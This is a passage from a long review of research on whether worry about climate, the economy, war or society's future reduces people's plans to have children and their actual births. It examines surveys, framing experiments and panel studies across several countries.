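When Aran and colleagues added political orientation to a model without most of the other adjustments, the odds ratio for planning no children fell from 1.89 to 1.56. They estimate that politics mediates about a quarter of the link, which would mean that climate anxiety moves people to the left and that this changes their plans. But if left-wing people worry more about the climate and also want fewer children for unrelated reasons, that quarter would be confounding. The statistics would be the same in both cases, and Aran and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is unclear. In *Exploring climate-reproductive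 concern* (2025), a study of 334 childless Americans, political leaning was the only social or demographic characteristic that differed between people with more and less concern about having children in a changing climate.

Religion probably also explains some of the link between environmental worry and wanting fewer children. Among Arnocky's students, being religious was linked to wanting more children about as strongly as worrying about pollution was linked to wanting fewer. Rackin and colleagues found that religiosity and political identity explained part, but not all, of the link between environmental attitudes and family size.

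Adjusting for politics has become harder because American politics and family plans are now more closely connected. Rackin and Gibson-Davis (2024), in *Youth's political identity and fertility desires*, found that differences in religiosity and attitudes to gender and childbearing fully explained why young Republicans wanted more children than young Democrats before 2004. Since then these differences have explained only part of the gap, and in 2014–2019 Republicans were less likely than Democrats to want no children. Some evidence suggests that the link with environmental attitudes was stronger in 2017–2019 than before. This could mean that young people had become more alarmed, or that environmental opinions had become a better guide to which party they supported.

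Stone also proposes that some women worry more about everything. The number of worries a woman chose from the list predicted her childbearing ideals, intentions and number of children better than any single worry did. A general tendency to worry probably doesn't fully explain the results of other studies, because Aran and colleagues still found a link with climate anxiety after adjusting for general psychological distress. In the study of 334 childless Americans, climate anxiety distinguished people with more concern from those with less, but depressive symptoms did not.

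### Two readings of the same Swedish survey

Bastianelli's Swedish data came from the Generations and Gender Survey, which Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother (2025) also analysed in *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment*. Among 8,027 respondents, they found little evidence of a notable connection between climate worry and fertility. In the paper's supplement, climate worry has a correlation of −0.04 with the number of children people had, and so accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in that number. Its correlation with ideal family size is −0.02. The researchers' own institute, the Institute for Futures Studies, reports in *Swedes worry about the environmental consequences of childbearing* that they found no clear connection with intentions either.

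The difference between the two analyses is fairly easy to explain. Bastianelli found a weaker link in Sweden than in Finland and Estonia, and only among childless people who wanted to remain so. Jylhä and colleagues also included people over 40, most of whom had finished having children before climate change became a prominent worry. Averaging over everyone can easily hide an effect on a minority of young people.

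The same survey also shows that a question's wording can reverse the result. People with more children worried slightly less about climate change but slightly more about the prospects of coming generations (a correlation of 0.06). Both differences are tiny, but a researcher who had asked only about coming generations might have reported that worried people have larger families, much as De Rose and Testa did.

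Jylhä and colleagues then ran a second survey of 683 Swedes. Most thought that environmental considerations should influence people's decisions about having children, because of both the life the child would have and its effect on the planet. The researchers also asked how far respondents had had fewer children, or none, to reduce their own impact on the climate. After adjustment for age, relationship status, other attitudes and other climate actions, the most worried people were no more likely than others to say they had done this. The adjustment may hide some effect of worry, because worried people also do more for the climate. People without a partner, younger people and those who did other things for the climate, such as avoiding flights, were more likely to say they had. Many of the single and young respondents would have had few or no children by then anyway, and may have counted this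 as a contribution to the climate.

The funding came from Swedish public research bodies and from a grant on sustainable population from the Global Challenges Foundation, which is concerned with global catastrophic risks. A funder with that interest is unlikely to have preferred a finding of no clear effect.

### Trust and hope in Switzerland

Comolli (2023), in *Social Climate, Uncertainty and Fertility Intentions*, looked beyond climate worry to a broader loss of confidence in society. The study used the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people every year. Between 2004 and 2021, a period that included the Great Recession and the Covid-19 pandemic, it followed 5,663 people in couples who had one child or none. They were asked whether they planned to have a child in the next 24 months and could answer yes, no or "don't know".

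Comolli measured the mood of each canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state, rather than respondents' own beliefs about the future. For trust, the study averaged residents' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how far most people can be trusted. For optimism, it used a European survey that asked people whether they found it hard to be hopeful about the future of the world. The analysis compared each person's answers across years, so lasting traits such as a religious upbringing could not produce the results.

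Trust made no measurable difference to whether childless people said yes or no, but it did affect how many were unsure. When average trust in a canton rose by one point, the share answering "don't know" fell by about 3 percentage points, from a typical level of about 5 per cent. One point is a large change, almost twice the standard deviation of the canton averages.

Average optimism about the world's future had little effect on plans for a first child, but growing disagreement about it lowered them. In cantons where residents' views had become one standard deviation more divided, childless people were about 9 percentage points less likely to plan a child. About a quarter of them planned one to begin with. Becoming unemployed lowered the chance of planning a first child by about 6 points.

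This estimate is fragile, however. The optimism question was available only for 2006 and 2012, and only 117 of the childless people gave a yes or no answer in both years. The rest could not contribute to the estimate, because the method compares each person with themselves over time. Comolli also points out that data from these years cannot capture the pandemic.

Comolli also used the trust data to compare periods. After the recession, in 2014–2018, childless people in cantons where the social mood had worsened tended to change their plans from yes to no, while parents of one child became unsure. During the pandemic the pattern reversed, with parents moving towards no and childless people towards "don't know". Comolli suggests that the recession did more lasting damage to young people without children, whereas the pandemic was hardest on parents, many of whom lost their childcare. If so,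 people were reacting mainly to hardship in their own lives rather than to fear for the world.

Comolli's Swiss study left out everyone who said they never wanted children, the group that accounted for Bastianelli's result. It can therefore show people hesitating or postponing, but not people who had already decided against children because they had lost hope.

### From plans to births

A link between worry and plans affects the birth rate only if people act on their plans. People follow through on plans to have no children far more reliably than on plans to have a child soon.

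How much a change in plans affects births depends on which plans change. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the people who plan a child within three years have one in that time, compared with 2 per cent of those who plan none. If fear moves 50 people from planning a child to planning none, births among them fall from 25 to 1. The fall is about half the change in plans because 25 of the 50 would not have had a child in that period anyway. If fear instead leads them to say "not yet", births may fall just as much over those three years, but most of the babies may be born later. A teenager who wants three children instead of four lowers the average in a survey but may never affect a birth, because relatively few people have four children.

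For this reason, Bastianelli's finding about people who want no children deserves more weight than a small difference in the average number of children people want, as long as the worry came before the decision. A survey taken at one time cannot establish whether it did.

The Cardus survey allows a rough comparison between plans and births. At ages 40 to 44, women whose plans were influenced by climate worry had about 0.1 fewer children than they intended, and other women had about 0.2 fewer. The two groups had 0.4 and 0.8 fewer children than their ideal number, respectively. The small gap between intentions and births doesn't mean that young people's plans are accurate, because a woman who wanted three children at 25 may say at 43 that she intends two if she has two and expects no more.

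Stone also notes that the difference between worried and unworried women shrinks from 0.6 children in ideals to 0.4 in intentions and about 0.2 in births by ages 35 to 44, when it is no longer statistically significant. He found significantly fewer births among worried women only at ages 30 to 34, which suggested to him that they were postponing children rather than giving them up. But fewer than one in ten women in their forties said that climate worry influenced their plans, so there were few worried women to compare. Many had also made their choices in the 2000s, when climate worry was much less common. For both reasons, their births are weak evidence of what today's worried 25-year-olds will do.

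Comolli argues that the effect on births is probably larger than the effect on plans. Uncertainty may make people less likely to plan a child, and it may also stop some of those who do plan one from going ahead. Only studies that follow the same people over years can show whether the effect shrinks or grows between plan and birth.

Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Fertility intentions and fertility decline in Sweden* describes research comparing large surveys from 2012 and 2021. Intentions to have a child fell markedly over those years, along with births. Intentions fell in almost all groups in society, so a cause that affected only the most anxious people is unlikely to explain the decline.

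## Experiments that change the imagined future

Surveys struggle to separate worry from the politics and religion that often go with it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads the bad news. If a computer picks 500 people to read that unemployment will rise and another 500 to read nothing, both groups will contain roughly the same share of churchgoers, left-wing voters and people who already want three children. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the story must have caused the difference. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, since people's family plans can't affect whether they read the story.

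These experiments are less realistic than studies of real events. Researchers cannot assign a war at random, so they randomly assign a description of one, and they record what participants say a few minutes later rather than whether those participants have a baby.

### Made-up news about the economy

For *Narratives of the Future Affect Fertility* (2022), Vignoli, Minello and colleagues brought 837 heterosexual couples to laboratories in Florence and Oslo between June 2019 and early February 2020 to test the theory that the stories people hear about the future shape their family plans. A third of the participants read a mock newspaper article forecasting three years of rising unemployment, short-time work and insecure contracts, especially for the young. Another third read a forecast of the opposite, and the rest read nothing. The researchers asked the readers to imagine themselves in the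 future they had read about, then asked everyone to rate their intention to have a child in the next three years from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely yes").

| Average intention to have a child (0–10) | Florence | Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bad forecast | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Read nothing | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Read the good forecast | 6.9 | 5.2 |

The good forecast had a larger effect than the bad one in Florence, while the reverse was true in Oslo. Vignoli and colleagues describe the effect of the bad forecast in Italy as not statistically significant, but in their regression a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The gap came mainly from women, as the Italian men who read the bad forecast answered much like the men who read nothing. In Norway, the bad forecast lowered the intentions of both sexes.

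Job security made a similar difference. The good forecast had the largest effect on people in temporary jobs, while the bad one had a clear effect only on people with permanent contracts, especially in Oslo. Vignoli and colleagues conclude that a story about the future influences people most when it differs from their current circumstances. If so, bad news has little effect on people who already expected it. An experiment in a country where most people are pessimistic could therefore find a small effect even if pessimism had already lowered everyone's fertility plans, including those of participants who read nothing.

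Women in both cities became less keen on motherhood after reading that jobs were disappearing, so the results did not support the theory that a child offers certainty in an uncertain life.

Matera and colleagues studied 331 Italian couples who read the same kinds of article over the same months as in the Florence study. Many were probably the same couples, so the results don't independently confirm the Florence findings. They do help explain the difference between the sexes. The bad forecast changed women's attitudes to having a child, their sense of what family and friends expected of them, and their confidence that they could manage it. Men's views on these changed only after the good forecast. Each partner's beliefs were also linked to the other's intentions, so a story that only one of them has read could affect the plans of both.

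These participants were real couples rather than the students usually used in laboratory experiments, and the recruiting agencies did not tell them beforehand what the experiment was about. But the couples who read an article said what they would intend if its forecast were true, while the others stated their plans. The experiment therefore measures how much an economic slump would matter to people who were sure it was coming, not how much an ordinary news story changes what people expect.

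The averages also don't show whose plans changed, which matters for births. Intentions in Florence were 0.7 points lower on average after the bad forecast. That could happen if most people became slightly less keen, or if one in ten dropped from 8 to 1 and nobody else changed.

### Climate news and students

Bisi, Sturm and Van Bavel (2024), in *Climate change and fertility desires*, applied the method to climate change. In May 2023 they recruited 431 childless university students from Belgium and Italy, mostly through professors who passed on a link. One group read a text that ended with extinctions, water shortages and rising mortality, another read one that ended with new policies and research, and a third read neither. All participants then rated their desire for biological children from 1 to 7.

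Among the Italians, the average was 4.7 in the group that read nothing and 3.7 in the group that read the pessimistic text. Among the Belgians, the averages were 4.5 and 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bisi and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic text lowered the desire for children in both countries. But when their regressions sorted the students into low, middling and high desire and adjusted for age, gender, sexual orientation and relationship status, the text had no statistically significant effect in either country.

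The optimistic text raised desire slightly among the Belgians but lowered it among the Italians. One possible reason is that both texts opened with the same account of heatwaves, damaged ecosystems and threats to food and water. Bisi and colleagues suggest that any climate text may prompt students to think about what a child would add to the problem. The questionnaire also began by asking everyone, including the students who read nothing, how worried they were about climate change, which would tend to shrink the differences between the groups. On the other hand, the students knew that the survey was about both climate change and having children, which may have led some to give the answers they thought the researchers expected.

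### War and climate against income and housing

Neither of these experiments shows how much a danger matters compared with the ordinary obstacles to having a child. *Parenthood decisions in uncertain times* (PNAS, July 2026), by a team from Bocconi University in Milan and the demographer Maria Letizia Tanturri, compares the two. According to the University of Padua's *Few children?* (2026), more than 8,000 people aged 20 to 44 in Italy, Germany, the United States and Argentina read pairs of scenarios about an imaginary couple's circumstances. From each pair, they chose the scenario in which the couple would decide to have a child.

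Some features of the scenarios concerned the couple's own life, such as their income, housing security, access to childcare and division of housework. Others concerned the world around them, including the climate, the economic outlook, the state of democracy and international conflicts. The researchers varied the combinations, so a couple might have a good income in a country heading towards war.

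This design separates influences that usually occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that separate coin tosses decide whether each scenario has a secure or insecure income and a stable or worsening climate. Respondents choose 60 per cent of the scenarios with a secure income and 40 per cent of those without, a difference of 20 percentage points. They choose 54 per cent of the scenarios with a stable climate and 46 per cent of the others, a difference of 8 points. Because the coin tosses are independent, secure incomes are equally common in both climate groups, so income can't explain the 8-point difference.

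In all four countries, income and stable housing were central. Childcare and a fairer division of housework also made respondents more likely to choose a scenario, but less so. Stability in the wider world had a significant influence too, and the kind that mattered most varied from country to country:

| Country | Which conditions in the wider world mattered |
|---|---|
| Argentina | The economy and the climate played a crucial role |
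| Germany | Fear of war and of a crisis in democratic institutions weighed more heavily than elsewhere |
| Italy | No single concern clearly outweighed the others |
| United States | International conflict mattered less than elsewhere |

The German and Argentine results are what one might expect from a country close to the war in Ukraine and one with a long history of inflation, though respondents were not asked where their concerns came from. Income and housing were also prominent in the UNFPA survey, although people there could skip any factor on the list. Here every respondent read about the state of the world alongside the couple's rent, so it is unsurprising that more of them took world conditions into account. The University of Padua's *FER-MO* explains that the project behind the survey began with the question of whether the pandemic, economic trouble, geopolitical tension and the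 climate crisis were changing Italians' reasons for having children.

The results indicate how much weight people give to war relative to income, but not how many births a war would prevent, because respondents had to pick one scenario from every pair. Someone who thinks the couple would have a baby in either scenario will presumably still choose the peaceful country, and so will someone who thinks they wouldn't have a baby in either. Both answers count as an effect of war, although neither person thinks war would change the number of births. The announcement therefore goes beyond the evidence when it presents the study as confirmation that global uncertainty affects decisions about having children.

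Respondents were also judging an imaginary couple, so even people who want no children could say what would matter to a couple who might want them. But people may hold an imaginary couple to standards they would not follow themselves. The sociologists Kathryn Edin and Maria Kefalas interviewed poor single mothers in Philadelphia and Camden for a book published in 2005. The women knew that society expected them to finish their education, find steady work and marry before having children. They saw little prospect of meeting those conditions, so they did not wait. If asked to choose between imaginary couples, many of them might well have chosen the one with the secure income.

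### Imagined money and real money

If answers about imagined circumstances predict births, they should at least stay the same when researchers make their purpose less obvious. Behrman, Marshall and Percheski (2026), in *Economic resources and parity among US women*, tested this by making the number of children one of six features that varied at random in family scenarios. Another was money, which ranged from struggling to pay the monthly bills to having plenty left over. In September and October 2023, they showed 1,794 American women aged 18 to 35 five pairs of scenarios each and asked which scenario in each pair they preferred.

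Behrman and colleagues found no evidence that these women favoured larger families more strongly when the bills were easy to pay, as they should have if money determines how many children they want. In most earlier experiments, people learned about a couple's or a country's finances and then answered a question about children, so they could easily guess that the two should be connected. Behrman and colleagues did not ask about finances or children, so the women had no such cue. The comparison is imperfect, because choosing a family one would like is different from planning a birth in the next three years.

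Lotteries offer a better check because they hand out real money more or less at random. Behrman and colleagues cite research on American lottery winners aged 25 to 44, which found that winning led people to have children slightly earlier but did not change how many they had. Cash payments to Alaska residents slightly raised births in the short term. Yet in another experiment they review, Americans who imagined earning a higher hourly wage wanted larger families. A prize ought to encourage births at least as much as a wage rise, because it helps pay for childcare without increasing the income parents lose by staying home. In this case, people's answers about imagined money suggested a larger effect on family size than real money had.

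Fear may not follow the same pattern, because dread can build up over years of news, whereas a lottery win changes someone's bank balance in a day. Reading one article in a laboratory is a brief exposure, so the experiments could understate the effect of a lasting belief while overstating how much people would act on what they have just read. Researchers would need to return to the participants years later to find out. That would be difficult in Florence and Oslo because the sessions ended just before the Covid-19 pandemic, which exposed everyone, including those who had read nothing, to far worse news than the mock article contained.

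People who sincerely plan to have a child often don't have one in the time they planned. Vignoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which 62 per cent of Italians who definitely intended to have a child within three years did so. In Norway, 57 per cent of those who intended to have one within four years did.

### Reminders of death

A frightening future lowers the quality of life that people expect for a child, and it can also make them think about their own death. Psychologists call this second effect *mortality salience* and have studied it separately. In a typical experiment, some participants write a few sentences about how they feel about dying and what will happen to their bodies, while others write about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. The idea comes from terror management theory, according to which people cope with knowing that they will die by attaching themselves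 to things that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a child.

In *From the Grave to the Cradle* (2005), Arnaud Wisman and Jamie Goldenberg found that men who had just thought about death wanted more children than men who had not. Women showed no such effect. Wisman and Goldenberg suspected that a career, like children, gives people a sense of lasting worth, and that many women saw children as a threat to their careers. When the researchers first presented motherhood and a career as compatible, women also wanted more children after thinking about death.

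Later experiments agreed only in part. Immo Fritsche and colleagues (2007) found in Germany that reminders of death strengthened the wish for children in both women and men. Paul Mathews and Rebecca Sear (2008) found the effect only in men in an internet experiment. The effect may depend on circumstances, as Wisman and Goldenberg argued, or some of the results may be chance findings from small samples.

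Large replications have since made the second explanation more plausible. In *Many Labs 4*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants. In the original, American students who had written about death more strongly preferred an essay praising the United States to one criticising it. The new experiments found little or no sign of this effect, whether or not the laboratories had followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory replied that many of the laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappeared in some analyses that excluded them. *Many Labs 4* did not test whether thoughts of death make people want children, but Wisman and Goldenberg used the same kind of reminder, so their finding now needs its own large replication before it warrants much confidence.

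If the effect does hold up, it would not contradict the scenario experiments. A man who has just written about his own funeral has learned nothing new about the world his child would grow up in, but a child now offers him a way to leave something behind. Someone choosing between a peaceful country and one close to war is thinking about how a child would fare and whether the parents could cope, and may not think about their own death. The same person could therefore want a child more after the first exercise and less after the second.

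A real danger would usually involve both, and no experiment described here has varied the two together. The theory does suggest when each should matter more. A soldier about to leave for a distant front may want a child because the child is likely to outlive him. A couple who expect a nuclear war to reach their own city do not have that reason, because their child would die with them.

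## Studies that follow people until they have children or do not

In a panel study, researchers question the same people over several years, so they can record how worried someone is and then see whether that person becomes a parent. Experimenters rarely follow participants long enough to do this. Panel studies also don't rely on people guessing what they would do in an imaginary situation, and a birth can't have influenced an answer given years earlier. But while experimenters can decide who reads bad news, researchers running a panel study can't decide who is worried, and worried people may differ from others in politics, religion or temperament.

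Six analyses of this kind cover fears for the environment or society. They use only three surveys, one Dutch, one German and one British, none of which included a question about human extinction. The results range from no clear link to a drop of more than half in one subgroup.

### Pessimism about the next generation

Katya Ivanova and Nicoletta Balbo (2024) studied societal pessimism, the belief that life will be worse for the next generation than it is today. This is a general gloom about the future rather than one particular fear. They used a Dutch panel whose organisers pick households at random from a national list of addresses and send them online questionnaires. From 2010, everyone who joined the panel answered 18 questions about how living conditions for the coming generation would compare with the present, on a scale from 1 ("much worse than today") to 7 ("much better than today").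 Ivanova and Balbo reversed the scale so that high scores meant pessimism.

The researchers included women under 40 and men under 45 who had no children when they joined and had filled in the yearly family questionnaire at least twice. Of these 1,807 people, 262 became parents by 2022. The researchers counted each year a person was still childless as one observation and estimated the chance of a first child in that year. They adjusted for age, sex, education, year of joining, and whether the person had a partner a year earlier.

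A woman with a partner, of average age for the sample, had a 9 per cent chance of a first birth in a given year if she expected the next generation to live about as well as people do today. The chance was 15 per cent at the optimistic end of the scale and 6 per cent at the pessimistic end. Very few people were at either end. The average score was almost exactly "the same as today", and about two thirds of people were within one point of it.

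The scale measures milder concerns than fear of catastrophe, such as purchasing power, housing, jobs and the stability of romantic relationships, so a high scorer may only expect housing to become more expensive. Ivanova and Balbo also left out the three questions on the physical environment. In 2020 they had asked some panel members about their own future as well as the next generation's, and people gave much the same answers about the environment for both. Including those questions hardly changed the result.

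The researchers then tested the five remaining areas one at a time. Each extra point of pessimism about relationships or money was associated with 12 per cent lower odds of a first birth in a given year (the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The figure for paid work was 11 per cent, and all three results were statistically significant. The estimates for social mobility (9 per cent) and well-being (8 per cent) were not, but they are too close to the others for the study to show that some areas matter more.

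Ivanova and Balbo checked whether pessimists were simply unhappy people. Scores on the pessimism scale correlated only weakly with depressive feelings (0.11), satisfaction with one's finances (−0.11) and emotional stability (−0.09). The main result held after they adjusted for depressive feelings and financial satisfaction. They did not adjust for religion or politics, which could account for some of the link between pessimism and having children.

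In the same model, people who joined the panel later had fewer first births than earlier joiners of the same age. Joining two years later was associated with about as large a drop as being one point more pessimistic. Average pessimism was much the same in every year's intake from 2010 to 2021, so a rise in this kind of pessimism probably does not explain why later joiners had fewer first births, even though pessimistic individuals had fewer births than optimistic ones.

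Pessimists in this panel seem to hesitate about having children more than they reject the idea. In *Societal pessimism and trajectories of fertility expectations among Dutch non-parents*, Ivanova (2025) grouped 1,260 childless women and 1,110 childless men by how their expectations of having children changed from year to year. The largest group of women consistently expected to have children, about 24 per cent were uncertain, and 13 per cent settled early on expecting none. The uncertain women were the most pessimistic and the committed ones the least, a difference that remained after adjusting for depression, income satisfaction, partnership and education. Differences among the men were not significant. In Bastianelli's three-country survey, by contrast, worry about the climate was most closely linked to wanting no children.

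### From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

A drop of one or two percentage points in the yearly chance of a first birth can add up, because most people have many years in which to become parents. Ivanova and Balbo estimate a coefficient of −0.18 for one extra point of pessimism, which means multiplying the odds of a first birth by e to the power of −0.18, or 0.835. At the midpoint, a yearly chance of 9 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.09 ÷ 0.91 = 0.0989. One point further towards pessimism, the odds are 0.0989 × 0.835 = 0.0826, and the yearly chance is 0.0826 ÷ 1.0826, or 7.6 per cent.

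| Expectation for the next generation | Yearly chance of a first birth | Still childless after ten years | First child within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.0% | 0.910¹⁰ = 39% | 61% |
| One point more pessimistic | 7.6% | 0.924¹⁰ = 45% | 55% |

The plausible range for the coefficient is −0.32 to −0.05, so the more pessimistic woman's ten-year chance could be anywhere from 50 to 59 per cent. The true gap may be as small as 2 percentage points or as large as 11.

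The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for ten years, although it rises through a woman's 20s and later falls. It also assumes that she has a partner throughout. Having a partner multiplied the odds of a first birth by about seven, while moving from one end of the pessimism scale to the other changed them by a factor of three. If pessimistic people are less likely to find or keep a partner, adjusting for partnership will have hidden part of the effect of pessimism.

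The ten-year figures can't show whether the more pessimistic woman never has a child or only has one later. At 7.6 per cent a year, she would take nearly 12 years to reach the 61 per cent chance that the other woman reaches in ten, so the difference can also be described as a delay of about two years. Someone who wants a first child at 28 may easily still have one after a two-year delay, but someone who starts at 38 may not.

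### One German survey, two answers

The longest record comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has asked people every year since 1984 whether they are very, somewhat or not at all concerned about protecting the environment. *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers up to 2020 in two ways.

First, they took 833 people whom the survey had followed from youth to age 40 and looked up each person's most common answer between the ages of 16 and 23. For about 60 per cent, that answer was "very concerned". At 40, these people were no less likely than the others to be parents and had about as many children. This is the only panel result described here that comes close to measuring completed family size.

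Then they followed 6,730 childless people, most of them teenagers at the start, and recorded 1,488 first births. Each year they compared people who had been very concerned the year before with everyone else, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, marital status and place of residence. The first-birth rate was about 7 per cent lower among the very concerned, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The rate was 13 per cent lower among very concerned men and almost the same among women. In the Dutch panel the link was clearer among women, so neither difference between the sexes looks reliable.

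The exception was people born before 1970, among whom the very concerned had a first-birth rate 0.77 times that of their peers, a statistically significant difference. The same ratio would have lowered the ten-year chance for the Dutch women above from 61 to about 52 per cent. Most of these Germans were in their teens or early 20s when acid rain was killing the country's forests and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Peters and colleagues suggest that living through a catastrophe when young may affect decisions about having children many years later.

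That explanation fits their other results poorly. They had expected the link to be strongest in the oldest and youngest generations, but among people born from 1990 on, who grew up with the climate debate, those who were very concerned were if anything more likely to have a first child. Peters and colleagues also tested four generations separately, which gives almost a one in five chance of at least one significant result even if concern had no effect in any of them. In West Germany in the 1980s, environmental concern was also associated with support for the new Green Party, so the older group's result may partly reflect politics.

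Kateryna Golovina and Markus Jokela used the same survey and found clearer links across a wider range of worries. In *Personal and social worries associated with the likelihood of having children* (2024), they report that people were less likely to have children if they worried about peace, environmental protection, climate change, their health, immigration to Germany or hostility towards immigrants. Childless people who worried a lot about the economy in general were 25 per cent less likely to become parents, and those who worried a lot about climate change were 16 per cent less likely.

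Worry about peace, the closest measure to fear of war in any of these panels, is on the list. So are worry about immigration and worry about hostility to immigrants, which are usually the concerns of opposite political camps. It seems unlikely that each of these worries separately stops people from having children. A general unease about society, or a habit of worrying, could produce the whole list, as Stone suspected from his Canadian survey. Golovina and Jokela adjusted for personality traits and political attitudes, and the link with worries about society and the environment remained, so neither fully explains it.

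Golovina and Jokela's earlier draft, *Worries about different life domains and the likelihood of having children* (2023), linked worry about the economy to a 22 per cent lower rate of having children and worry about climate change to a 21 per cent lower rate. It also linked worries about crime and job security to fewer births, but not worry about peace. The published article adjusts for political attitudes as well and gives its figures for childless people. Either change could have moved the estimates, so the link between worry about peace and fewer births, which appears only in the published article, deserves little weight by itself.

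Two teams can also get different results on environmental concern from the same German survey because they compare different groups and cover different periods. Peters and colleagues compared the very concerned with everyone else, whereas Golovina and Jokela's draft compared the highly concerned with the unconcerned. In an invented example, 10 per cent of people are unconcerned, 60 per cent are somewhat concerned and 30 per cent are very concerned, and their yearly first-birth rates are 10, 9 and 8 per cent respectively. The rate for the very concerned is then 20 per cent below that of the unconcerned, but only about 12 per cent below that of everyone else. The survey also did not ask about climate change until 2009, whereas Peters and colleagues' data go back to the 1980s.

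### Three analyses of one British survey

Britain has a similar large household survey, Understanding Society, which interviews the same people every year. Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024), in *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, used it to follow 1,972 people who were childless in 2012–14. About 24 per cent of them had a child six years later.

The researchers scored people's habits and beliefs separately. The questions about habits covered actions such as switching off lights, taking fewer flights and carrying one's own shopping bags. The questions about beliefs included whether the environmental crisis had been exaggerated and whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, income, marriage, region, health, life satisfaction and optimism. People whose habits were one standard deviation greener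 than average were 2.8 percentage points less likely to have had a child. For a comparable difference in beliefs about climate change, the gap was 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

In the study's most striking comparison, a person two standard deviations greener than average had a 19 per cent chance of having had a child, compared with 29 per cent for a person two standard deviations less green than average. The authors note that these are extremes. Only 35 people in the sample were that green, and only 23 were that far below average.

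If fear for the child's life were keeping people from having children, belief in a coming disaster should predict births at least as well as green habits such as carrying a shopping bag. Habits were the stronger predictor, which fits guilt about emissions better. This also fits an explanation that Powdthavee and colleagues discuss, in which people who value independence over possessions both live more greenly and want fewer children. The evidence against fear is not strong, however, because the estimate for beliefs is uncertain enough to include a drop of 2.7 points, nearly as large as the drop for habits. Adjusting for optimism may also have removed some of the effect of beliefs, since people who expect a disaster are presumably less optimistic.

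A six-year follow-up is too short to tell whether people are postponing children or have decided not to have them. If an environmentalist has her first child at 36 instead of 33, a study that ends when she is 35 would count her as childless.

In *Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?*, Ivanova and Rüttenauer (2025) looked for this pattern in the same survey, using data on 11,951 women and 8,117 men followed from 2009 to 2022. They scored people on environmentalism in the first round and tracked who became parents at different ages. In their mid-20s to early 30s, strong environmentalists had slightly lower expectations of having children than weak environmentalists, and the gap in who actually had children was larger. This fits Comolli's argument that uncertainty can stop people from carrying out plans they still hold. The gap in parenthood widened from age 25 to 35 and narrowed by 42, which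 Ivanova and Rüttenauer interpret as postponement.

The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey ran for 13 years and so followed nobody from age 25 to 42. The later part of the curve comes from women who were already in their 30s when the survey began and who grew up before climate change was prominent in the news. Environmentalists may eventually catch up, or environmentalism may never have had much to do with childbearing in the older generation. Peters and colleagues followed Germans to age 40, which is a better test. They found no lasting difference, but the people they followed were also born before the mid-1980s.

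Weychert and colleagues asked whether births change when the news gets worse. They counted articles on climate topics in The Guardian and The Sun each month, matched the counts to 3,245 British women by the newspaper each was likely to read, and looked at conceptions of first children. Overall, the chance of a first birth was 10 per cent lower when coverage was heavy, but the difference was not statistically significant, and political allegiance made no difference. The survey had also asked the women how they felt about their current lifestyle and the environment. Among those who said they would like to do more for the environment, the chance was about 60 per cent lower when coverage was heavy. It did not change among women who were happy with what they did.

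This estimate is far larger than any other from the panels, and there are good reasons to doubt it. About half of the women wanted to do more. If their births had fallen by 60 per cent while the rest hardly changed, the overall drop should have been about a third, but it was a tenth. Heavy coverage also came mostly in the later years of the study, when British birth rates were falling anyway. The analysis adjusts for age, education and marital status but not for the calendar year. The survey also did not measure how much climate news each woman saw. Weychert and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that coverage rises during floods and heatwaves, which could affect people directly.

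The three British teams also defined environmentalists differently. A woman who has given up flying and cycles to work scores high on the habits that Powdthavee and colleagues measured. But she may also tell the survey that she is happy with what she does, which would put her in the group that Weychert and colleagues found to be unaffected by the news. The teams also used different age groups and adjustments. Because they studied many of the same people, their three findings of some kind of negative link are not independent confirmations. If the survey happened to recruit an unusual set of environmentalists, all three findings would share the error.

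### Whether having children changes the worry

In a survey taken at one time, an effect of having children can look like a cause. If having a baby made people twice as likely to worry about the climate, the survey would find many worried parents, and researchers might conclude that worry leads to larger families. If new parents were too tired to follow the news, the survey would find more worry among the childless, which could be misread as evidence that worry prevents births.

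Peters and colleagues tested for such changes by following 1,302 Germans from age 20 or younger for at least 20 years and comparing each person with themselves before and after having a child. Between the ages of 20 and 45, the estimated share who were very concerned about the environment fell from 34 to 9 per cent among people who stayed childless and from 32 to 11 per cent among parents. Parenthood may have slowed the decline a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had their first child before 25 were more concerned at every age than people who never had children, which suggests that the two groups differed before parenthood.

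*Does the birth of a child really change parents' environmental and climate concerns?* (idw, 2025) describes how Gundula Zoch and Nicole Kapelle used the same German survey to follow people from two years before a birth to ten years after it. They had answers from 12,198 people about the environment and from 7,028 about climate change. Concern dipped slightly in the first years after the birth and later rose slightly above its earlier level. Milfont and colleagues (2020) similarly found that parenthood may make people more aware of climate change without altering their environmental attitudes.

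Since these changes are so small, reverse causation through parenthood can't explain much of the negative link in any of the surveys. It is still a problem for one of the British results. As a check on their main analysis, Powdthavee and colleagues estimated how quickly people with different habits had a first child, using the average of each person's habits in 2012–14 and six years later. By the second date some of them were parents, and a baby can easily change how often someone drives or turns on the heating. The main analysis avoids this problem because it measured habits only at the start.

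A harder problem is that deciding to have a child may itself make people more optimistic, perhaps because they want to believe that the child will have a good life. If they fill in a questionnaire after deciding, their optimism will seem to have led to the birth. Ivanova and Balbo measured pessimism only once, when people joined the panel, so some of the optimists may already have been trying to conceive. Leaving out births in the first year or two after joining would be a simple check. Peters and colleagues used the previous year's answer so that a known pregnancy couldn't affect it, but a couple can easily decide to have a child more than a year before the birth.

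### How small an effect these studies could detect

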